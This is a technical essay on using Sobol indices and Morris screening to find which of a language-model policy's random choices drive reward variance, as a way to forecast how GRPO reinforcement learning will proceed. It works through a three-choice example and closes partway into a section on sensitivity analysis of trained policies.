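# Locating the sources of a policy's behavioural variability before reinforcement learning

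## Why the source of a model's variability matters for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits reinforcement learning with a large part of the jump in reasoning ability that began at the end of 2024.

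Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces some of the time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on one or a few processors, describes a search agent whose attempts all failed a format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and the agent learned nothing. After a short round of imitation training on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and the agent began to learn from the same reward.

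A model therefore learns from differences between its attempts, and the source of those differences matters. It may learn no more from a thousand attempts that differ only in phrasing than from one, but it can learn from attempts that differ in an early choice of approach that determines whether they succeed. Engineers have long used sensitivity analysis to trace variation in a system's output back to its inputs. Two of its best-known tools are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs, and Morris screening, which needs less computation and changes one input at a time to rank the inputs by how far the output moves. The question is whether such an analysis, done on a model before training, can predict how the training will go.

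### Policies, rollouts and advantages

A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, where the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, from the prompt to the end of the response, including any replies from tools.

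In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each rollout, returning 1 if the final answer matches or the unit tests pass, and usually 0 otherwise. The policy's performance on a prompt is then its success probability $p$. Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for independent rollouts. When $p$ is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@64 is about 47%. The gap between those figures reflects occasional successes of the kind that reinforcement learning can amplify.

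A reward means little without a comparison. An expected score of 0.7 is excellent in a state where the policy averages 0.3 and poor where it averages 0.9. The advantage of an action makes the comparison explicit:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take in $s$. The same action has advantages of +0.4 and −0.2 in the two states just described.

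### How GRPO turns scored rollouts into an update

Older algorithms estimate $V$ with a second neural network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each rollout with others on the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

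$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The update then raises the probability of every token in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further in the same direction once it has moved by a set fraction, typically about 20%. In the original experiment, with 64 attempts per question, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

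Under this formula, if all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts earn the same reward. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason, but notes that a hard problem with one lucky success would then count for less.

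GRPO also gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, however long the rollout is, so a decisive step and a stray comma get the same weight. On average, the updates add up at positions where the choice of token affects the expected reward. They cancel at the other positions, because the expected reward there depends only on the state, and a quantity that depends only on the state adds nothing to the expected gradient. Any single group is still noisy, so training also changes the policy at positions that have no bearing on success.

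### Where the randomness enters

Lambert writes the probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ as a product:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \Pr(\text{prompt})\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Pr(\text{next state} \mid a_t, s_t)$$

Each factor introduces randomness. The first term covers the draw of the prompt from the training set. The term $\pi$ covers the sampling of each token, and the temperature setting controls how varied the samples are. The last term covers the environment. For example, a search engine may return different pages for the same query, and a simulated customer may reply differently to the same message. When a model only writes text, this term drops out because the next state is the old text plus one token.

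Hardware arithmetic is another source of variability, which the formula leaves out. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero, where the most probable token is always chosen and the output should never vary. They tried twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests handled together), settings that most researchers never report. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or just under three problems out of thirty. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation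 was zero.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues instead that the same computation on the same batch gives identical bits every time, and that results differ because the batch changes with how many other people are using the server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the differences to batching. Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied both the batch size and the hardware, so their measurements are consistent with either explanation. In both cases, sensitivity analysis needs to hold some inputs fixed while others vary, and fixing the random seed does not fix the numerics.

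### Token entropy and behavioural entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. At position $t$ of a response, the token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ coming next. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for an even choice between two. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from the model Qwen3-8B. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was all but settled. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss.

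These values add up over a response. The probability of a response $Y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over responses gives the chain rule:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[H_t\right]$$

The average at each position covers the openings the policy produces, and positions after a response ends count as zero. An uncertain position on a branch the policy rarely reaches therefore adds little to the total.

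The total mixes two things that training treats very differently. Behavioural entropy, not a standard term, means here the spread over kinds of action or outcome, with differences of wording ignored. If $B$ is the kind of action that a response amounts to, then

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(B \mid x) + H(Y \mid B, x)$$

The first term is behavioural entropy and the second is the spread of wordings within each kind. Suppose an agent can either search the web or answer from memory. It always searches, and it announces the search in one of eight equally likely phrasings. Its total entropy is $\log 8$, about 2.08, and its behavioural entropy is zero. A second agent searches half the time and has one fixed phrasing for each action. Its total entropy is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and all of it is behavioural. The first agent looks three times as exploratory when measured by token entropy, but only the second agent's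 rollouts can be used to compare searching with answering.

The split between variation in kind and variation in wording depends on how someone sorts the responses. Categories that are too coarse hide differences that affect the reward, while overly fine ones count changes in wording as changes in kind.

### Reward variance and how to divide it

Unlike entropy, which doesn't depend on the reward, reward variance measures how much the reward varies between rollouts on the same prompt. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

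The law of total variance divides a variance by source. For any random quantity $X$ that might affect the reward $R$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid X]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X)\right]$$

The total variance is the variance of the average reward across the values of $X$, plus the average variance that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose $X$ is the prompt and there are two training sets. In one, the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. In the other, it solves every prompt half the time. Both have a mean reward of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, but the variance lies entirely between prompts in the first set and entirely within prompts in the second. GRPO has nothing to learn from in the first set, because all the responses in each group get the same reward.

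Variance can be divided the same way for a decision inside a rollout. Suppose the second agent above succeeds 90% of the time when it searches and 10% when it answers from memory. The total variance is again 0.25. The two success rates are each 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the choice accounts for $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of the variance, or 64%. This 64% share is the choice's first-order Sobol index, and 0.16 is also the mean squared advantage of the two actions. If the choice were between eight phrasings of one action, all with the same success rate, its share would be zero.

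The result depends on the policy as well as the task. If the agent searched 99% of the time, the choice would matter just as much to any single attempt, but its share of the variance would fall to about 7% because the alternative would be so rare. The index is therefore a poor guide to which decisions are important in general, though it may still be a good guide to which decisions have effects that show up in training.

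### Three forecasts

If variation is the raw material of training, measurements of it should support three forecasts.

The simplest forecast is that training stalls where rewards do not vary within a prompt. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Testing this forecast requires sampling a group of rollouts on each training prompt and estimating the reward variance within each group. Sensitivity analysis would also identify the source of that variance. The source matters because an unreliable tool can make rewards unequal, and so produce non-zero advantages, but the policy cannot learn to reproduce successes that were due to chance.

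Entropy can also collapse during training, meaning that token entropy drops sharply and the policy rarely tries anything new. Verma describes a loop in which rewarding successful tokens narrows the distribution, and a narrower distribution finds fewer new successes. Forecasting a harmful collapse would require knowing both token entropy and behavioural entropy at the start, because losing spare phrasings does little harm but losing whole strategies may do a lot. Even a correct forecast of entropy may not predict the final score. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that lower entropy went with less diverse responses, but entropy's correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on instruction following. A model they held near its starting entropy kept improving, and on AIME 2024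 it overtook the one whose entropy collapsed.

The remaining forecast is that updates concentrate on a few decisions. Wang and colleagues trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched ordinary training on an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from a minority of positions. But entropy is only a proxy, because it reflects how many options are plausible at a position, not whether the reward depends on which one is chosen. A direct test would estimate each decision's share of the reward variance before training, by sampling many continuations from each candidate action, and then check whether the policy changed most at the decisions with the largest shares.

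A literature search in December 2026 found no study that computes such indices on a language model, commits to a forecast, then trains the model and compares the result with the forecast. Related work uses the same mathematics for other purposes. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) computes Sobol indices for a reinforcement-learning controller, with features of a simulated flow as the inputs. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) comes closer because it divides the variance of a policy that builds its output step by step. However, its inputs are components of uncertainty about the reward, whereas all three forecasts concern the policy's own random choices.

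## Sobol indices and Morris screening worked on a policy with three choices

The example policy makes three independent choices in every rollout. It picks an approach, which is sound with probability 0.2. It then executes that approach, with a 0.5 probability of doing so correctly, and words the answer in one of eight equally likely ways. The reward is 1 if the approach is sound and the execution is correct, and 0 otherwise, so the policy succeeds in 10% of rollouts and the reward variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

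The wording never affects the reward, but it accounts for 3 of the policy's 4.72 bits of entropy. One bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. Execution accounts for 1 bit and approach for 0.72.

### First-order and total indices

Write the output as $Y = f(X_1,\dots,X_k)$, where the $X_i$ are the inputs. In the example, $Y$ is the reward and the $k=3$ inputs are the choices. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that the input explains alone:

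$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the output's averages at each value of the input. Rollouts with a sound approach earn 0.5 on average and the others earn nothing. The variance of those two averages, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04, so the approach has an index of 0.04/0.09 = 0.44. Rollouts with correct execution earn 0.2 on average and the others earn nothing, which gives a variance of 0.01 and an index of 0.11. Every wording earns 0.1 on average, so wording has an index of 0.

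These indices add up to 0.56. The other 0.44 comes from the interaction between approach and execution, since neither earns anything without the other. The gsa-module documentation page *Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* derives the general rule. Any function of independent inputs splits into a constant, one term for each input, one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output.

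The total Sobol index of an input collects every term in which that input appears. With $X_{\sim i}$ standing for all the inputs except $X_i$, it is

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index of a choice is the average variance that remains when the other choices are fixed, divided by the reward's total variance, which is 0.09. If the execution is correct, which happens half the time, the reward depends on the approach and has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the execution is wrong, the reward is always 0. The average variance is therefore 0.08, which gives the approach a total index of 0.89. Execution affects the reward only when the approach is sound, so its average variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and its total index is 0.56. The total index of wording is also 0, as before.

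The total indices add up to 1.44 because the interaction counts once for approach and once for execution. PyApprox's tutorial *Sensitivity Analysis* lists the rules for independent inputs. A total index is never smaller than the first-order index of the same input. First-order indices add up to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1, and both sums equal 1 only if there are no interactions.

The gsa-module documentation recommends first-order indices for finding the input whose removal would reduce the variance most, and total indices for finding inputs that can safely be held fixed. Confusing the two can hide important choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example based on decisions in a data analysis. Switching either of two interacting decisions moves accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other. Another decision always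 moves accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. The interacting decisions have first-order indices of zero but larger total effects than the 4-point decision. A linear regression without interaction terms gave them no importance, and scores based on random forests also ranked the 4-point decision highest.

A policy also makes its choices in order, which neither index takes into account. Splitting the variance in that order would attribute 0.04 of it to the approach and 0.05 to the execution, which add up to exactly 0.09. A later section develops this split for whole rollouts.

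### Estimating the indices from samples

The example has only 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 combinations of choices, so an analyst could score each one once and weight it by its probability. With more inputs, this soon becomes impossible and the analyst has to sample. The obvious sampling method uses two nested loops, one over values of the input and one over everything else. According to gsa-module, this takes $2kN^2$ runs for both kinds of index, or six million runs for three inputs and $N = 1{,}000$.

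A design due to Sobol and Saltelli needs fewer runs. It uses two tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and one column per input. Each row holds a full set of randomly drawn choices. For each input $i$, the analyst copies $A$ and replaces column $i$ with the same column from $B$, which gives a hybrid table $A_B^{(i)}$. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes this as common practice. With $k$ inputs there are $k+2$ tables, so the design takes $N(k+2)$ runs, or 5,000 in the example.

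Suppose a row of $A$ is "sound, correct, wording 5" and has a reward of 1, while the matching row of $B$ is "unsound, correct, wording 2" and has a reward of 0. The hybrid row for approach is "unsound, correct, wording 5", which has a reward of 0. The hybrid rows for execution and wording are "sound, correct, wording 5" and "sound, correct, wording 2", and both have a reward of 1. In this row, only the change of approach affected the reward.

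Two formulas turn such comparisons into indices. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, give these as the most efficient pair:

$$V_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(B)_j\left[f(A_B^{(i)})_j - f(A)_j\right]$$

$$V_{Ti} \approx \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[f(A)_j - f(A_B^{(i)})_j\right]^2$$

Dividing each by the variance of $Y$ gives the first-order and total indices. The formula for $V_{Ti}$ works because a row of $A$ and its hybrid share everything except input $i$, so only that input can make their rewards differ. For approach, the rewards differ in 16% of rows on average, so $V_{Ti}$ is half of 0.16, or 0.08, as before.

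The formula for $V_i$ works because a row of $B$ and its hybrid share only input $i$, so any tendency for them to succeed together must come from that input. With a shared approach, both succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, whereas two unrelated rows both succeed with probability 0.01. The difference is the 0.04 calculated above. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, call this design pick-freeze and express $V_i$ as a covariance between the paired outputs.

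The gsa-module documentation gives a typical range of 100 to 10,000 for $N$. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, suggests at least 1,000 and advises repeating the analysis with larger samples until the indices settle. Rewards of 0 or 1 make the estimates noisy. In the example, 1,000 rows require 5,000 rollouts on a single prompt, and the first-order index of execution still has a standard error of about 0.035, nearly a third of its true value of 0.11, even if the reward variance is known exactly.

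Estimating every interaction separately takes far more runs. Costa and colleagues put the pick-freeze requirement at $2^k n$ runs for $k$ inputs and samples of size $n$, so 20 choices would require over a million times $n$. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) describes designs that estimate first-order and pairwise indices with only $2n$ runs, however many inputs there are, although the number of runs this approach needs for total indices still grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Grouping a policy's existing rollouts by the choice made in each and comparing the average rewards gives a first-order index without any new runs, but it can miss a choice that acts only in combination with others.

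### When the sound approach is rare

Now suppose that the policy finds the sound approach with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2. The reward variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0005, a factor of 180, but approach still has the largest indices. Its first-order index rises from 0.44 to 0.50 and its total index from 0.89 to almost exactly 1, while the total index of execution falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

To see why the shares hold up, let $a$ be the probability of a sound approach and $e$ the probability of correct execution. The variance is $ae(1-ae)$, and the indices of approach are

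$$S = \frac{e(1-a)}{1-ae}, \qquad S_T = \frac{1-a}{1-ae}$$

As $a$ shrinks towards zero, the variance vanishes but these ratios approach $e$ and 1. Training depends on the variance because GRPO requires unequal rewards within a group. A group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures 57% of the time under the original policy and 0.4% of the time under the new one. To forecast where training will stall, we therefore need the raw variance as well as the shares.

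Estimation can also fail when success is this rare. There is a 37% chance that none of the 2,000 rollouts in tables $A$ and $B$ succeeds. If none does, the estimated variance is zero and the indices are undefined. The PyApprox tutorial uses a model of a bending beam in which one output also has zero variance, because it is the same whatever the inputs, and excludes that output from the analysis. For a policy, excluding the prompts with no observed variance would remove those on which training is likely to stall.

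The shares can also change a lot as training succeeds. If the policy learns to choose the sound approach 90% of the time, the first-order index for approach falls to 0.09 and the index for execution rises to 0.82. Execution is then the main source of failure, so an index computed before training may be a poor guide to later updates.

Engineers face a similar problem when they are unsure how their inputs vary. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) recommends recomputing the indices under altered input distributions and showing those that change most alongside the originals. For a policy, it is natural to shift the distribution towards whatever training is likely to reward. If there are few enough combinations to score individually, this needs no new rollouts, because only the weights given to the combinations change.

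### Morris screening

Morris screening takes far fewer runs. Its basic quantity is the elementary effect, which is the change in output when one input moves by a step $\Delta$ and the others stay where they are:

$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k) - f(x_1,\dots,x_k)}{\Delta}$$

The analyst starts from a random combination of inputs and changes them one at a time, without changing any back. This path of $k+1$ runs yields one elementary effect for each of the $k$ inputs. With $r$ paths from different starting points, the method takes $r(k+1)$ runs. The IMMM-SFA chapter gives 4 to 10 as the usual number of paths, and gsa-module gives 10 to 100.

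Morris screening ranks the inputs by their mean absolute effect, $\mu^*$, which measures how far each input moves the output on average. The standard deviation of the effects, $\sigma$, measures how much an input's effect varies across the input space. A large $\sigma$ suggests that the effect depends on the other inputs or that the response is nonlinear, but $\sigma$ alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

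In the example, if each two-way choice is coded as 0 or 1, its elementary effect is the difference in reward between the two options. One path might start at "unsound, wrong, wording 3", which earns 0. Switching to a sound approach still earns 0, because the execution is wrong. Switching to correct execution then earns 1, and changing the wording leaves the reward at 1. The effects are 0 for approach, 1 for execution and 0 for wording. A path that started with correct execution would have shown an effect of 1 for approach.

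If the starting points cover all the options evenly, approach and execution each have an effect of 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, so each has a $\mu^*$ of 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5. Wording scores 0 on both measures. Ten paths take 40 runs, compared with 5,000 for the Sobol estimates. With four paths, there is a one in sixteen chance that approach shows no effect.

Using several starting points is essential. A simpler method changes one input at a time from a single baseline, but if that baseline is "unsound, wrong", no single change earns a reward, so all three choices look irrelevant. Venton and Wright criticise this method for ignoring interactions, and cite a survey in which 34% of the papers examined used it.

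Morris screening ranks approach and execution equally, and it gives the same answer whether the policy finds the sound approach 20% of the time or 0.1% of the time. The reason is that it switches between options evenly, however rarely the policy takes them. For a choice with two options, the connection to the total index is simple. If the policy takes one option with probability $p$, and $\delta$ is the change in reward from switching, then

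$$V_{Ti} = p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much the policy varies the choice, and $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$ is the mean squared effect of switching it, with the other choices drawn from the policy. For approach, their product is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 under the original policy and about 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 under the policy that varies approach less. Morris screening leaves out $p(1-p)$ and gives every combination of the other choices equal weight.

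| Measure | Sound approach in 20% of rollouts | Sound approach in 0.1% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Approach, first-order and total index | 0.44 and 0.89 | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Execution, first-order and total index | 0.11 and 0.56 | 0.0005 and 0.50 |
| Wording, first-order and total index | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Morris $\mu^*$ for approach, execution and wording | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 |

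Morris screening measures the effect a choice could have, rather than the effect it has under the present policy, so it cannot predict a stall by itself. Combined with the raw variance, it might help explain one. If a choice has a large Morris effect on a prompt with almost no variance, the policy rarely tries an option that would raise the reward. Imitation training of the kind that rescued Verma's search agent could then teach the policy to try that option. If the Morris effects are also near zero, the useful option may be missing from the list of choices, or may require several changes at once.

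### Tokens are not independent inputs

Everything so far has assumed independent choices, but each token of a language model depends on all the earlier ones.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy always executed a sound approach correctly and an unsound one wrongly. Knowing either choice would settle the reward, so both would have a first-order index of 1. But once either choice is fixed, the other cannot vary, so both would have a total index of 0. It makes no sense for a choice to explain all of the variance alone and none of it in total. Venton and Wright warn that the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are correlated, and conclude that it is unsuitable then.

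Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, found a milder version of this problem. They scored 39 organisations on how economically they use language models, then computed Sobol indices for the three measures behind the score. One measure, which compares how often an organisation reuses stored text with how often it stores new text, had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. They attribute this to the measure's correlation of −0.30 with another measure. That may not be the full explanation, because they also state that the estimator samples each measure separately from its own distribution, which makes the inputs independent whatever the correlation in the original data. Sampling error could therefore have caused some or all of the reversal. Wong and colleagues sensibly treat the indices as approximate.

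A language model can avoid the problem if the analyst takes the random numbers that select the tokens as the inputs, in place of the tokens themselves. At step $t$, the model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score called a logit, $\ell_{t,v}$, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One way to sample is to draw a random number $U_{t,v}$ for every token from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, add it to the logit, and take the token with the highest sum:

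$$a_t = \arg\max_v\left(\ell_{t,v} + U_{t,v}\right)$$

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. It explains that the method is equivalent to ordinary sampling but also records the noise, so a program can replay it later.

In the example, the logits for approach can be the logarithms of the probabilities, −1.61 for sound and −0.22 for unsound. Adding noise of 1.9 to the sound logit and 0.3 to the unsound one gives 0.29 and 0.08, so the policy picks the sound approach. If the probability of a sound approach drops to 0.001, its logit becomes −6.91. The same noise then gives −5.01 for sound and 0.30 for unsound, so the policy picks the unsound approach. All the randomness is in the noise, and the policy determines which choice each draw of noise produces.

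*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the whole generation process this way, with fresh, independent noise at every step. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), each token is a deterministic function of the text so far, the model and the noise. The full response, and therefore its reward, is then a function of the prompt and the noise vectors $U_1, \dots, U_T$. Because these vectors are independent, their Sobol indices are well defined. This last point is an inference from the mathematics, since the papers use the noise for a different purpose. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes that purpose as finding out how a given sentence would have read if the same model had first undergone some intervention.

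Each step needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. An analyst can treat all the numbers for one step as a single input and swap them between tables as a block. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) did this with a block of 100 random values alongside two ordinary inputs. The standard deviation of its estimates was about 0.06 with 500 rows, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 5,000.

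The number of steps is a harder problem. For a response of 1,000 tokens, 1,000 rows would require about a million rollouts on one prompt, and ten Morris paths would require about 10,000. But each Morris step would redraw the noise at one position, so the new token would come from the policy's own distribution and the method would no longer show what rare options could do. Grouping the steps into a few stretches, such as the plan, the working and the final answer, brings the Sobol analysis back to a few thousand rollouts. But the same position can play different roles in different responses. The fortieth token may determine the approach in one response and be a comma in another, and an index for position 40 averages over both.

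The indices also depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose a policy writes two words, each "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and earns a reward if they match. With Gumbel noise, the noise at the second step determines the second word regardless of the first. Knowing the noise at only one step doesn't help predict the reward, so both steps have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Another sampler could use its second random number to decide whether to repeat the first word. It would produce the same texts with the same probabilities, but the second step would have a first-order index of 1 and the first step would have a total index of 0.

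*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* handles the same ambiguity by using Gumbel noise, which has a useful property: if the noise is held fixed and the logits change, the chosen token changes only if another token has become more likely relative to it. This makes Gumbel noise a reasonable convention, but anyone who reports single-step indices should name the sampler. The index for all the noise from the first step through step $t$ avoids the ambiguity, because the only effect of that noise is to fix the text up to that point.

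### Turning text into numbers

Sobol indices require a numerical output, which a verifiable reward provides. A common criticism of variance-based methods, as Venton and Wright point out, is that two distributions can have the same mean and variance but very different shapes. This can't happen when the reward is always 0 or 1, because the success probability then determines the whole distribution. The criticism still applies to rewards with many possible values.

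If the question is about behaviour, someone must first sort the responses into classes. For classes without a natural order, the simplest output is a separate 0 or 1 for each class, such as 1 if the agent searched the web and 0 if it didn't. Ordered classes can share one scale, but this requires assuming how far apart they are.

In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated ecosystem of predators and prey. They coded total extinction as 0, survival of the prey alone as 0.5 and coexistence as 1, and acknowledged that the middle value was an approximation. For the Sobol analysis, they replaced these codes with the probability of coexistence predicted by a neural network trained on the simulation runs. The energy that prey gained from eating had a first-order index of 7.6% and a total index of 45.9%, so it acted mostly in combination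 with other inputs. These indices were calculated from the network's predictions, so its errors affect them. The network classified 80.1% of runs correctly, while the simulation's randomness limited the maximum possible accuracy to 89.6%.

Replacing single outcomes with probabilities or averages also changes what the indices measure. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) runs its model several times at each setting and averages the results, which multiplies the number of model runs by the number of repeats. If an analyst did the same with the three-choice policy, fixing the approach and the wording and averaging over execution, the first-order index of approach would rise from 0.44 for single rollouts to 0.80 for averages of five and close to 1 for averages of many. It rises because averaging removes variance due to execution. GRPO scores single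 rollouts, so a forecast of its behaviour should keep that variance.

Some choices arise only in some rollouts. An agent that answers from memory, for instance, never chooses a search query. Rewolinski and colleagues faced the same problem in data analysis, where only Bayesian methods require choosing a prior. They compute the importance of such a choice over the cases where it applies and report what proportion of cases that is. Both figures are needed to find the choice's contribution under the whole policy. In the three-choice example, execution affects the reward only after a sound approach. It accounts for a variance of 0.25 in those rollouts, which are 20% of the total, so it contributes 0.05 under the whole policy. Their framework also accepts a probability for each option. When it uses means and variances and every combination of options is possible, its normalised scores are the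 Sobol indices.

### Negative estimates and small indices

With more than a few inputs, most indices are small and sampling noise can hide them. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models select and run sensitivity analyses, and tests it on a standard test function with 15 inputs. With 25,000 samples, both the first-order and total Sobol estimates for eight of the inputs were negative in all three sessions, although a true Sobol index cannot be negative. The true first-order indices of those inputs were below 0.004, far smaller than the errors in the 2008 study with 5,000 rows.

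The formula for $V_{Ti}$ given earlier averages squares and cannot give a negative result, so the system must have used a different one for its total indices. First-order estimates subtract one noisy average from another, so they can easily fall below zero when the index is very small.

Venton and Wright advise against rounding negative estimates up to zero, which some analysts do, because an estimate that has not settled doesn't indicate what its final value will be. They recommend plotting the indices against sample size and adding a dummy input that has no effect on the output. Any apparent effect of the dummy shows how large the errors are. In the three-choice policy, wording could act as the dummy, as long as the scoring program ignores it.

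An analysis of single tokens would have hundreds of inputs with indices near zero, and some would look important by chance. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) proposes a threshold to filter these out and demonstrates it on a function with 1,000 inputs. The method mirrors the negative estimates, which can only be noise, around zero to estimate the spread of the noise, and counts an index as significant if it is more than four standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly what the 2008 study found with 1,000 rows, the threshold would be 0.16, so the first-order index of execution in the example, at 0.11, would not pass.

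## Sensitivity analysis of trained policies and repeated model runs

Researchers have computed Sobol indices for trained policies, but with inputs other than the policies' own choices. Others have run language models many times and divided the variation in the results by source. GRPO can learn from a source of variation only if it differs between rollouts on the same prompt and the policy controls it.

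### Uncertainty about the reward

*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* studies generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects in steps and learn to produce each finished one with probability proportional to its reward. The reward often comes from a model fitted to limited data, so different data would have led to a different policy. The study measures how much each step of the policy depends on which data were available.

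It first trains a few dozen GFlowNets, each on a slightly different version of the reward. Principal component analysis then compresses the differences between these rewards into a few uncorrelated numbers, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$. For each action $k$ at a given step, the study fits a polynomial known as a polynomial chaos expansion:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_K} \approx \sum_j c_j\,\varphi_j(\mu)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the action and $p_K$ that of a reference action. Apart from the constant one, the polynomials $\varphi_j$ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term, and the Sobol indices follow from the coefficients without further sampling. Suppose the coefficients are 3 for a term in $\mu_1$ alone, 1 for a term in $\mu_2$ alone and 1 for a term in both. The variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11,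 so $\mu_1$ has a first-order index of 9/11 = 0.82 and a total index of 10/11 = 0.91.

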